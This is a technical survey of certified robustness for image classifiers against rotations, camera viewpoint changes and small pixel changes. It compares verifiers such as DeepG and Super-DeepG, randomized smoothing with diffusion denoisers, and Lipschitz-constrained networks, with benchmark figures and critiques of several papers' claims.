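The simplest bounds have no slope (*a* = *c* = 0), so each pixel has just a lowest and a highest value. Passing these ranges through a network is called interval bound propagation. It is fast, but it doesn't track how pixels change together. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.5 + θ and 0.3 + θ for θ between 0 and 0.1, and a neuron subtracts the second from the first. The result is always 0.2, but interval arithmetic uses only the pixels' separate ranges, 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.4, so it gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3. With linear bounds, θ cancels and the result is exactly 0.2.

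Linear bounds lose precision at the network's nonlinear steps. The most common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a neuron's input is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, the ReLU is linear and the bounds stay exact. If the input could have either sign, the verifier has to enclose the ReLU's bent graph between straight lines. For inputs from −1 to 1, the upper line is (input + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. Every such neuron adds some slack, which later layers combine.

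### DeepG

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced the verifier DeepG, which treats each pixel's colour value as a single curve over the rotation angle. DeepG fits a lower and an upper line to this curve, each in three steps.

1. **Fit.** Rotate the image to a sample of angles within the interval. For each pixel, find the line that stays below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap. A general-purpose linear programming solver does this.
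2. **Bound the slope.** The curve may still dip below the line between two samples. DeepG therefore computes a Lipschitz constant *L* for the gap between curve and line.
3. **Correct.** Divide the interval into pieces and measure the gap at the middle of each. Within a piece of width *w*, the gap can be at most *Lw*/2 smaller than at the middle. The lowest gap this allows determines how far the line has to move down. DeepG keeps splitting the piece with the lowest value until *w* is below 2ε/*L*, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

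After the third step, the line lies below the curve at every angle in the interval. The TSS rotation certificate uses a similar safety margin, but applies it to the distance between whole images rather than to each pixel.

In one test on MNIST, *L* was 29 per radian, or about 0.5 per degree, on a colour scale from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.001, a 1° interval needs about 250 equal pieces.

### Semantify-NN and FGV

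Semantify-NN adds the transformation to the front of the network as extra operations, so the rotation angle becomes an input and existing verifiers for small input changes can be applied. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) explain in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that propagating bounds through such an image-to-image step often makes them loose. The verifier bounds each sine, cosine, maximum and absolute value separately, and the error from these bounds accumulates before the image reaches the classifier.

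*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) collects earlier results for CIFAR-10. For rotations within ±10°, certified accuracy is 20.2% with plain interval bounds, 49.4% with Semantify-NN and 62.5% with DeepG, although the networks may differ. For ±30°, DeepG falls to 10.6%, while TSS reaches 63.6%. DeepG handles each interval of angles separately, so a wider range should not loosen its bounds. The drop probably comes from using intervals that are too wide, since short ones make DeepG very slow.

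FGV (fast geometric verifier), from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, also bounds the operations one by one, using plain intervals. It makes up for this with speed. On a graphics card, it can split ±10° into 100,000 intervals of 0.0002° and process a CIFAR-10 image in about a second.

A verifier this fast can also be used during training. At each training step, the method picks a random angle, takes a short interval around it and computes the worst class scores that the interval bounds allow. It then adjusts the network to improve those scores. This favours networks on which interval bounds stay tight.

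For rotations of ±10° on CIFAR-10, FGV certifies 63.2% of images on a network trained this way, but no more than 23% on one trained only against pixel attacks. Shortening the intervals from 0.00002° to 0.000002° raises the second network's time per image from 44 to 443 seconds and leaves its figure at 23%. In principle, ever shorter intervals should bring the bounds arbitrarily close to the true values, so rounding errors may be preventing further improvement.

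### Super-DeepG

Noémie Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA wanted DeepG's precision at a speed closer to FGV's. Their tool Super-DeepG, released in April 2026, keeps the three steps but removes the iterative procedures so that a graphics card can process all pixels at once.

Super-DeepG does the first step without a solver. The best line must touch at least one sampled point, because a line touching none could move up, so the tool tries each sampled point as a pivot. The other samples limit the slope of a line through the pivot to a range. The average gap changes linearly with the slope, so the best slope is at one end of this range. It is the highest slope if the pivot lies to the left of the average sampled angle, and the lowest if it lies to the right. (The paper's formula swaps these two cases. A program that followed it would get looser lines, but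 they would still be valid after the third step.) The best line over all pivots is the one DeepG's solver would find. For translation, which has two parameters, the tool tries planes through three sampled points.

In the second step, Super-DeepG uses the slope bounds from PWL, a verifier introduced in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024). In the third step, it divides the interval at the start into enough equal pieces to match DeepG's precision in one pass.

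The table gives results on the first 100 test images of each dataset, with times per image. The networks had no training for geometric changes.

| Dataset and attack range | Benign accuracy | Certified accuracy | DeepG time | Super-DeepG time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79% | 75% (DeepG: 69%) | 248 s | 0.83 s |
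| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 72% | 69% | 278 s | 0.71 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation ±5° | 59% | 18% | too slow | 3.73 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling ±2% | 59% | 36% | too slow | 4.34 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, shearing ±2% | 59% | 48% | too slow | 3.16 s |

The largest speedup, a factor of 526, is in the first row. In the paper's other tests with matched settings, the speedup ranges from 27 to 392 times. Part of the speedup comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a V100 graphics card. DeepG also ran more slowly in this comparison than in its original publication.

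Faster verification also improves certified accuracy, because it allows shorter intervals. With 6° intervals on MNIST, Super-DeepG certifies 86% of images for ±30°. PWL, whose bounds consist of several line segments, reaches 91% with the same intervals but takes 28 seconds per image. With 1° intervals, Super-DeepG certifies 98% in less than half a second.

#### The Tiny ImageNet results

Every correctly classified image receives a rotation certificate on MNIST, compared with 88% on CIFAR-10 and 31% on Tiny ImageNet, where the rotation range is only half as wide as on CIFAR-10. The 18% figure is also imprecise, since with 100 images its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 26%. Without the same network's accuracy under attack, we can't tell how many of the missing certificates are due to loose bounds and how many to rotations that fool the network.

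FGV reaches 10% on this network with intervals of 0.0002°. With intervals of 0.0001°, it runs out of memory.

Cohen and colleagues also tested Tiny ImageNet networks trained with FGV's method. For rotations within ±5°, both verifiers certify 13% of 10,000 images, at a benign accuracy of 26%. Half of the correct answers are certified, compared with 31% in the earlier result, but there are far fewer correct answers. Given the margin of error on the earlier 18%, the two certified rates may not differ by much. They also come from different networks, so the training method is not the only possible cause of the difference.

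### Changes of camera viewpoint

Turning a camera to the side changes the perspective in a way that rotating the image cannot reproduce. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends PWL to such changes. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. The method assumes that the scene is mostly flat and that nothing moves in front of it.

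As with rotation, every pixel of the new view has a source point in the original picture. Let *u* be the pixel's horizontal distance from the centre, *f* the camera's focal length in pixels and ψ the angle by which the camera turns sideways. The source point's horizontal distance from the centre is then

*u*₀ = *f* (*f* sin ψ + *u* cos ψ) / (*f* cos ψ − *u* sin ψ).

The division accounts for depth and makes the pixel curves bend more than those of a plain rotation. It also creates an angle at which the denominator is zero and no Lipschitz constant exists. In the experiments, this angle was at least 72°, far outside the ranges tested. Durand and colleagues derived slope bounds for each kind of camera movement, fitted bounds made of two line segments to every pixel, and passed them to the verifier VENUS.

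They tested 100 images from each of three datasets. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll is an ordinary image rotation, and the sideways movement amounts to a shear. These two have the highest certified accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Changes of perspective are much harder to certify. On MNIST, certified accuracy for yaw falls from 76% within 1° to 25% within 5° and 0% within 10°.

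VENUS is a complete verifier, so with enough time it always determines whether the network is safe for the bounds it receives. But those bounds also include pictures that no camera movement would produce, so a failed case does not prove that a real movement causes the network to make an error. Splitting the range into shorter intervals, as Super-DeepG does, could tighten the bounds. Time limits also left 178 traffic sign cases without an answer. Durand and colleagues note that these traffic sign networks are known to be fragile against much simpler pixel changes. Replacing the black border with a mirror image of the sign did not help.

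The method was also tested on a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft. The classifier had no robustness training. The method certified 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

Bound propagation is slow even for small images. On CIFAR-10, computing the bounds took 1,859 seconds on average, and verification took another 41 seconds. For traffic signs, verification alone took almost an hour and a half.

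### GeoRobust and estimated constants

Wang and colleagues report "verified" accuracies for 18 ImageNet classifiers, including large vision transformers. Their tool, GeoRobust, searches for the worst combination of rotation, translation and scaling. It treats the network as a black box and does not propagate bounds.

For each combination, GeoRobust computes the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The image is safe if the margin stays positive over the whole attack range. The search treats this range as a box, with one side for each parameter. It divides the box into thirds, queries the network at the centre of each part and keeps dividing the most promising parts. When it stops, it takes the part with the lowest margin found so far and calculates

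*m* − *K̂r*,

where *m* is the margin at the centre of that part, *r* measures the part's size, and *K̂* is the steepest slope seen between points already queried. If the result is positive, GeoRobust counts the image as verified.

This would be a proof if *K̂* were at least as large as the true steepest slope and the chosen part contained the worst combination. The search doesn't establish either condition. Suppose the margin is 1.0 at almost every angle but drops to −0.2 within a window 0.1° wide. If all the queried angles fall outside the window, *K̂* is 0 and GeoRobust reports a lowest margin of 1.0 for an image that an attacker can rotate to cause a misclassification.

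Wang and colleagues prove that GeoRobust's search eventually finds the true minimum if the network has a Lipschitz constant. But the number of queries this takes depends on the constant's value, which isn't known for the classifiers in this test, though some other networks are designed to have a known one. They note that computing the smallest valid constant is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. The guarantee therefore holds only as the number of queries grows without limit, and the reported figures are estimates.

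The table shows five of the 18 classifiers. The attack combines rotations within ±20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction and scaling within ±10%.

| Classifier | Benign accuracy | Accuracy under the worst change found | "Verified" by GeoRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| Vision transformer (16-pixel patches) | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
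| Swin transformer | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| Large BEiT transformer | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

Only the second-to-last column gives a firm bound, an upper one. The last column is not certified accuracy. If it were, its 58.2% would be far higher than anything smoothing has achieved against a comparable attack.

GeoRobust's estimates may still be close to the true robust accuracy. In five tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, its "verified" accuracy matched the result of a fine grid search to the last reported digit. But a grid search can also miss failures, so this agreement does not prove that the estimates are lower bounds.

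*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) continues this line of work with a method called H²V. It runs a single curve through the whole box of parameters, so the search has only one dimension. It also estimates and refines its constant during the search. Zhang and colleagues ran it on ImageNet networks up to ResNet-152 and on vision transformers. They acknowledge that the search could settle on a local minimum and wrongly declare an image robust, but they give conditions under which the method is sound, and they found no wrong results on two benchmark collections. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless class H²V as unsound.

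### What stops bound propagation at ImageNet

#### Depth

Interval bounds grow as they pass through a network, even where the true range of values does not. If a layer rotates a pair of values by 45°, a square of possible values becomes a tilted square of the same size, but the upright box around it has to be 1.41 times as wide. The next such layer starts from that box and widens it by the same factor, so the box is 32 times as wide as the original square after ten layers and 33 million times as wide after 50.

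Linear bounds avoid this loss because they pass through linear layers exactly, but they lose precision at ReLUs. Looser bounds leave the sign of more neurons' inputs uncertain, and each of those neurons loosens the bounds on the next layer further. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) note that verifiers relying on such approximations fail on more images as networks get deeper or the allowed change gets larger.

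Complete verifiers avoid the loss by treating the two signs of an uncertain neuron as separate cases, but the number of cases can double with every uncertain neuron. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen speed this up by verifying similar images together, but the average speedup is 2.3 times, on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

#### Image size and memory

A verifier has to store bounds for every colour value and every neuron, and an ImageNet picture has 12 times as many colour values as a Tiny ImageNet picture. Rotation also moves pixels farther in a larger image. A 1° rotation moves the source point of a pixel at the middle of an edge by 0.3 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, where the pixel lies 16 pixels from the centre, and by 2 pixels in an ImageNet image, where it lies 112 pixels from the centre. Keeping the pixel bounds equally tight therefore requires angle intervals about one-seventh as long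 on ImageNet.

Bound propagation still lacks a way to keep the bounds tight, and to fit them into memory, on a network large enough to recognise 1,000 classes. The number of intervals is probably not the main obstacle. Super-DeepG checks 500 intervals of 0.02° on Tiny ImageNet in 3.73 seconds. At that rate, covering ±30° would take about 22 seconds per image, compared with 39 minutes for a TSS certificate on ImageNet.

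#### Training for tight bounds

Training can produce networks that are easier to verify but less accurate. Certified training against small pixel changes has the same limit, even without the complications of rotation. In this setting, the attacker may change each colour value by at most ε. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) used ε = 1/255 for Tiny ImageNet, which is one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

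Their method, AD-CERT, starts with a "teacher" network trained only to withstand attacks. A second network of the same design, the "student", then learns by minimising

(1 − α)*D* + α*B*.

*D* measures how much the student's class probabilities on an attacked image differ from the teacher's on the original. *B* is the student's loss under the worst class scores that interval bounds allow. The weight α balances the two.

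| Network, Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Benign accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| Student (AD-CERT) | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The teacher withstands attacks slightly better than the student, but it is practically impossible to verify. A leading verifier failed on all of the first 10 images within its 1,000-second limit. The student's certified accuracy is within three points of its accuracy under attack, so a perfect verifier could raise it by at most that much. Most of the student's shortfall comes from ordinary errors, because it mislabels 60% of the images before any attack.

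The results of earlier methods depend heavily on how they balance the two goals. Training on interval bounds alone gives 26.8% benign accuracy and 19.8% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP, which mixes the interval loss with the loss on attacked images, reaches 36.0% and 27.7%. CC-DIST, which also learns from a teacher but copies its internal features, reaches 43.8% and 27.9%.

When Melis and colleagues lowered α, benign accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Training with tighter bounds does not solve the problem either. Linear bounds consistently produce worse networks than intervals do, possibly because tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise.

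On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT certifies 65.1% of images against a change twice as large, and 35.8% at ε = 8/255. Melis and colleagues tested no dataset larger than Tiny ImageNet, and all their networks have seven layers.

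## Certified accuracy on ImageNet against small pixel changes

The TSS rotation certificate covers a range of angles with many small ℓ2 certificates, so better ℓ2 certificates could improve it. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of ImageNet test images against every pixel change with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5. Better training methods raised this to 57% by 2020, and several methods that use large pretrained models now exceed 70%.

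The pixel changes in these tests are tiny. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a picture, alters each value by a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit file. A change of length 3.0, the largest in the usual comparisons, alters each by about two levels.

### Denoised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues had to train their base classifier on noisy images. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which instead puts a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier. The two networks together serve as the base classifier, so the formula for the certified radius stays the same.

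Salman and colleagues trained their own denoisers and certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model instead, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, the model sees mixtures of the form

√α_*t* · *x* + √(1 − α_*t*) · ε,

where *x* is a clean picture, ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and *t* is the time step. As *t* grows, α_*t* falls from near 1 (an almost clean picture) to near 0 (almost pure noise). To certify an image, the method works as follows.

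1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the time step at which (1 − α_*t*)/α_*t* equals σ², and multiply the noisy image by √α_*t*. It now has the same mixture of picture and noise that the diffusion model saw at that step in training.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify this estimate with a standard network.
5. Repeat with new noise, 10,000 times in the ImageNet tests, and compute the certified radius from the vote.

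The diffusion model uses colour values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1. Noise of σ = 0.5 on the usual scale therefore becomes σ = 1.0 in step 2, which gives α_*t* = 0.5.

#### Why one pass is enough

To generate a picture, a diffusion model normally runs hundreds of times, adding a little fresh noise after each pass. Carlini and colleagues found that denoising with a single pass is faster and leads to more accurate classification. In the full process, the fresh noise destroys information about the original picture, and the model replaces that information with invented detail. In their examples, one pass produces a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while the full process produces a sharper one that may show something else.

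On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0, replacing a single denoising pass with a sampler that adds no fresh noise raised a vision transformer's accuracy on denoised images from 50.8% to 54.0%. But the sampler runs the diffusion model 35 times for every noisy copy.

Diffusion models also make better denoisers because they learn from many noise levels at once. Carlini and colleagues trained one model on CIFAR-10 with only σ = 0.5 noise, and a classifier recognised 60.1% of the images that model denoised at that level. With a model trained on the full range of noise, the figure was 72.3%.

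#### Results on ImageNet

Carlini and colleagues combined a public 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT-Large, a 305-million-parameter vision transformer that correctly labels 88.6% of clean validation images. They retrained neither model. The table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 images, and the radius 0 column shows the smoothed classifier's benign accuracy.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
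|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because sampling 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 3.2σ. Comparisons between papers usually take the best σ for each radius, so when a row lists 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0, the two figures come from different classifiers, and no single classifier in the table achieves both. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this problem by choosing the noise level separately for each image. It uses the same denoiser and a BEiT classifier of the same size on ImageNet, and reports strong results across radii with modest extra computation.

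In Carlini and colleagues' own comparison, their diffusion method beats all earlier ones only at radii up to 1.0, although they describe it as better up to 2. DRT, an ensemble method from 2021, has a certified accuracy of 39.8% at radius 1.5 and 30.4% at 2.0, slightly above the diffusion results, and 23.4% at 3.0, compared with 13.1% for diffusion. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model adds features of the wrong class, which mislead the classifier.

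### The classifier matters more than the denoiser

The jump from 49% to 71% at radius 0.5 combines the effects of two changes, a denoiser and a much stronger classifier. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives results that separate these effects, comparing ResNet-50, the kind of network TSS uses, with BEiT.

| Classifier and radius | Trained on noise, no denoiser | Standard training, with denoiser | DiffSmooth |
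|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 0.5 | 48.6% | 49.0% | 57.8% |
| ResNet-50, 1.0 | 37.0% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-50, 2.0 | 18.4% | 17.4% | 28.6% |
| BEiT, 0.5 | 70.2% | 71.1% | 77.2% |
| BEiT, 1.0 | 51.8% | 54.3% | 63.2% |
| BEiT, 2.0 | 32.0% | 29.5% | 37.6% |

Replacing ResNet-50 with BEiT adds about 22 percentage points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with or without a denoiser. Replacing noise training with a denoiser changes the result by at most four points, and sometimes lowers it. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the classifier, which also learned from a larger set of images than ImageNet. The denoiser's main benefit is that it lets researchers use a public classifier as it is.

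DiffSmooth improves on denoising alone by combining it with noise training. Simply putting the denoiser in front of a noise-trained BEiT lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 60.2%, presumably because the classifier was trained on noisy pictures and now receives smooth ones. DiffSmooth therefore makes 21 new noisy copies of each denoised picture, with noise no stronger than in the first round, and averages the classifier's class probabilities for them. The class with the highest average gets one vote.

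Without the denoiser, the second round of noise sharply reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a classifier trained at σ = 0.5 had a benign accuracy of 56.8% under ordinary smoothing. When Zhang and colleagues added a second round of equally strong noise without denoising first, accuracy fell to 2.2%.

The diffusion model takes most of the computing time. Denoising 10,000 copies of one ImageNet image took 553 seconds, and classifying them once with ResNet-50 took 11 seconds. At these speeds, denoising the copies for 500 test images takes about three days. DiffSmooth classifies each copy 21 times, which adds about four minutes per image.

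DensePure (Xiao et al., 2022) runs the full denoising process several times with different random seeds and takes a majority vote over the classifier's labels for the resulting pictures.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) train the classifier on the denoiser's mistakes. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce HyCAS, which adds randomness inside the network. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use no random noise and work with the features that a pretrained network computes.

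The table compares their certified accuracies on ImageNet with those of the two strongest diffusion methods from earlier years. The last column lists the diffusion methods that each newer paper includes in its main ImageNet comparison.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Diffusion methods in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSmooth (2023) | 77.2% | 63.2% | 37.6% | |
| DensePure (2022) | not listed | 67.0% | 42.2% | |
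| Training on denoiser errors (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | Reruns of the 2022 method of Carlini and colleagues |
| HyCAS (2026) | 55.6% | 41.1% | 24.8% | None |
| Gaussian mixtures (2026) | not listed | 45.7% (estimate) | 31.1% (estimate) | Carlini and colleagues, DensePure |

The DensePure figures are the ones Emmanouilidis and colleagues list. None of the three newer methods clearly outperforms DiffSmooth and DensePure at these radii.

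#### Training on the denoiser's errors

A diffusion model denoises a picture by estimating the noise and subtracting it. Hedayatnia and colleagues write the result as

denoised picture = *x* + √((1 − α_*t*)/α_*t*) · (ε − ε̃),

where ε is the true noise and ε̃ the model's estimate. The factor in front is the noise level on the model's colour scale, so the same estimation error does more damage under stronger noise. A standard classifier never saw pictures with such errors in training.

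Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised pictures helps, but most random draws of noise produce only mild errors, so Hedayatnia and colleagues look for harmful draws. For each training image, they draw random noise and modify it with one gradient step that raises the classifier's loss. They then denoise the image with the modified noise and train the classifier to label the result correctly.

Certification works as before. With an 87-million-parameter BEiT-v2 classifier, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 62% without fine-tuning, 68% after fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images, and 74% after training on the harmful ones. At radius 3.0, the figures are 13%, 22% and 29%.

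Hedayatnia and colleagues call their results state of the art, but the ImageNet evidence for this is weak. DiffSmooth's 77.2% at the same radius is higher than their 74%, which has a margin of error of about nine points because they tested only 100 images. However, their classifier has less than a third as many parameters as BEiT-Large, and the same training might help a larger classifier more.

#### HyCAS

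Each HyCAS block passes its input through three parallel branches, whose filters can't increase the distance between two inputs. The block also multiplies a copy of the features by random numbers between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the originals, which can at most double distances. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the network's average class scores change at most twice as fast as its input, so if the top class leads the second by Δ, the certified radius is Δ/4.

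That conclusion doesn't follow for a network with several blocks. If each block can double a distance, two can quadruple it and ten can multiply it by 1,024. The paper states that a block may multiply the whole network's constant by up to 2, but also that the constant for any stack of blocks is at most 2.

Some of the results depend on this bound. With σ = 0.25, HyCAS reports 5.42% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0. Certifying that radius with smoothing alone would require a fraction Φ(8) of the noisy copies to get the same label, with fewer than one in a thousand trillion labeled differently. No feasible sample could establish that.

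Even at face value, HyCAS's ImageNet figures do not improve on earlier results. Its 55.6% at radius 0.5 is below the 57% that earlier training methods had reached by 2020. HyCAS looks stronger in its own comparison partly because the plain-smoothing baseline there scores only 36.8% at that radius, whereas Cohen and colleagues published 49%.

#### Gaussian mixtures in a feature space

Emmanouilidis and colleagues start from FARE-4, a version of the image encoder CLIP trained to resist attacks. An encoder turns a picture into a list of features. They fine-tune FARE-4 so that the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud, and describe each cloud by its centre and shape. A new picture gets the class with the highest score. Each class's score depends on how far the picture's features are from the cloud's centre relative to the cloud's spread, on the cloud's volume, and on how common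 the class is.

This score has a simple formula, so they can calculate how far the features may move before another class overtakes the winner. In the simplest case, the safe distance is *m*/(2*c*), where *m* is the winner's lead and 2*c* is the steepest rate at which any rival's deficit shrinks at that point. To convert this into a distance between pictures, one divides by a local Lipschitz constant *L*, the fastest rate at which the encoder's features can change near the picture. (The printed formula applies *L* to only part of the denominator, which would make the radius too large whenever *L* is above 1.)

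Real features are only approximately Gaussian. If their distribution differs from the fitted mixture by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of *e*, certified accuracy is at most √(*e*/2) lower than it would be under the mixture. A divergence of 0.02 therefore lowers it by at most ten percentage points. This affects only predictions of accuracy on new data, because the certified radius for an individual picture depends only on the fitted mixture and the encoder.

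More seriously, the method estimates *L* from samples, using a technique called CLEVER, so the reported radii are estimates and not strict guarantees. The same is true of GeoRobust's "verified" accuracies for rotation.

The method's advantage is speed. Emmanouilidis and colleagues measured 2.7 minutes per ImageNet image, compared with 3.0 for plain smoothing, 25.6 for the method of Carlini and colleagues, and 36.5 for DensePure.

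### Networks with limited sensitivity

Other networks are designed to limit how fast the class scores can change, which gives a strict ℓ2 guarantee without random noise or an estimated constant. If the correct class leads every other class by at least 0.5, and no lead can change by more than 1 per unit of ℓ2 distance, then no pixel change with an ℓ2 length below 0.5 can alter the answer. In general, if the smallest lead is *m* and every lead has a Lipschitz constant of at most *K*, the certified radius is *m*/*K*.

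A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, but this bound is useful only if every layer's constant is very close to 1. With 32 layers of constant 1.1, the product is 21, and the certified radius shrinks by that factor. Most designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve ℓ2 distances. Orthogonal layers widen interval bounds but not the ℓ2 bound, so these networks avoid the widening that stops bound propagation from working on deep networks.

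Training them is difficult because an ordinary training step makes an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Earlier designs rebuilt the orthogonal matrices from unconstrained ones at every step, which is slow. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. It approximates this rotation with the first few terms of a series and removes the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

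A network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions in the picture, and most do this with convolutions, which compute weighted averages. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the channel, possibly also changing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and uses the orthogonal matrices to do the mixing. Without the shifts, its benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

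These simple operations allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They trained separate networks for the two radii in the table, one of which is 36/255 (about 0.14).

| Network | Parameters | Benign, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Benign, trained for 1.0 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
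| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | no result | no result |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | no result | no result |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1.0, LipNeXt improves certified accuracy by eight percentage points, but it has 40 times as many parameters as the network it is compared with. At radius 36/255, it is only half a point ahead of BRONet trained with generated images, although LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet.

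Adding parameters raises certified accuracy more when they make the network wider than when they make it deeper. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Quadrupling the depth of another 32-layer network raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

The best smoothing methods certify about three times as many images as LipNeXt at radius 1.0. But LipNeXt computes a certificate with no sampling error in a single run of the network, while smoothing needs 10,000 runs.

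### What these gains could do for rotation

If a stronger base classifier replaced the ResNet-50 in TSS, the rotation proof would still hold, and the only unknown would be how many images the new classifier could certify.

The 30.4% result leaves a lot of room for improvement. It uses pixel noise of σ = 0.5, under which Li and colleagues' classifier labels 46.2% of unrotated images correctly. Carlini and colleagues' newer denoiser and classifier reach 77.1% at the same noise level. In the TSS experiment, 66% of correctly labelled images received a certificate. If the same share held for the newer models, they would certify about 51% of images against every rotation within ±30°.

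This is only an illustration, because it assumes the newer models handle rotated pictures as well as upright ones. A limited search up to December 2026 found no ImageNet test of a rotation certificate that uses a diffusion denoiser. The General Lipschitz experiments of Korzh and colleagues, which cover other semantic changes, also use a ResNet-50.

#### What could go wrong

ImageNet diffusion models are trained mostly on upright photographs that fill the frame, but TSS would give them tilted pictures inside a black circular mask. A model might estimate the noise in these pictures less accurately, turn tilted lines towards the vertical, or fill the black corners with invented scenery. Any of these errors would reach the classifier, which was also trained mostly on upright images. Heavy noise makes the errors more likely because less of the original picture remains to guide the diffusion model.

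The certificate is especially sensitive to such failures because it requires a large enough radius at every grid angle. A model that works well up to 25° but poorly beyond that would certify almost nothing for ±30°.

Some of these problems have plausible remedies. The system could apply the black mask again after denoising, since the proof allows any processing inside the base classifier. Researchers could also fine-tune both networks on rotated and masked pictures, as Li and colleagues did with their ResNet-50. Fine-tuning networks of that size takes little compute; Korzh and colleagues report 3 to 18 hours on a single graphics card for theirs. Training on the denoiser's most harmful errors, with rotated images, might help further.

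#### Cost

Denoising 10,000 copies of a single image at each of 500 grid angles would take 3.2 days at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured.

Early stopping would shorten this considerably for easy images. If the first 128 copies at an angle all receive the correct label, the confidence bound supports a radius of about 0.65 at σ = 0.5, after allowing for 500 angles. An image that needs no larger radius at any angle would take about an hour, compared with an average of 39 minutes for TSS.

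#### Alternatives to a denoiser

A BEiT classifier trained on noisy pictures has almost the same certified accuracy at radius 0.5 as one with a denoiser. A simpler experiment would therefore be to fine-tune such a classifier on noisy, rotated and masked pictures. This would avoid the diffusion model's extra computation and its possible errors on tilted images.

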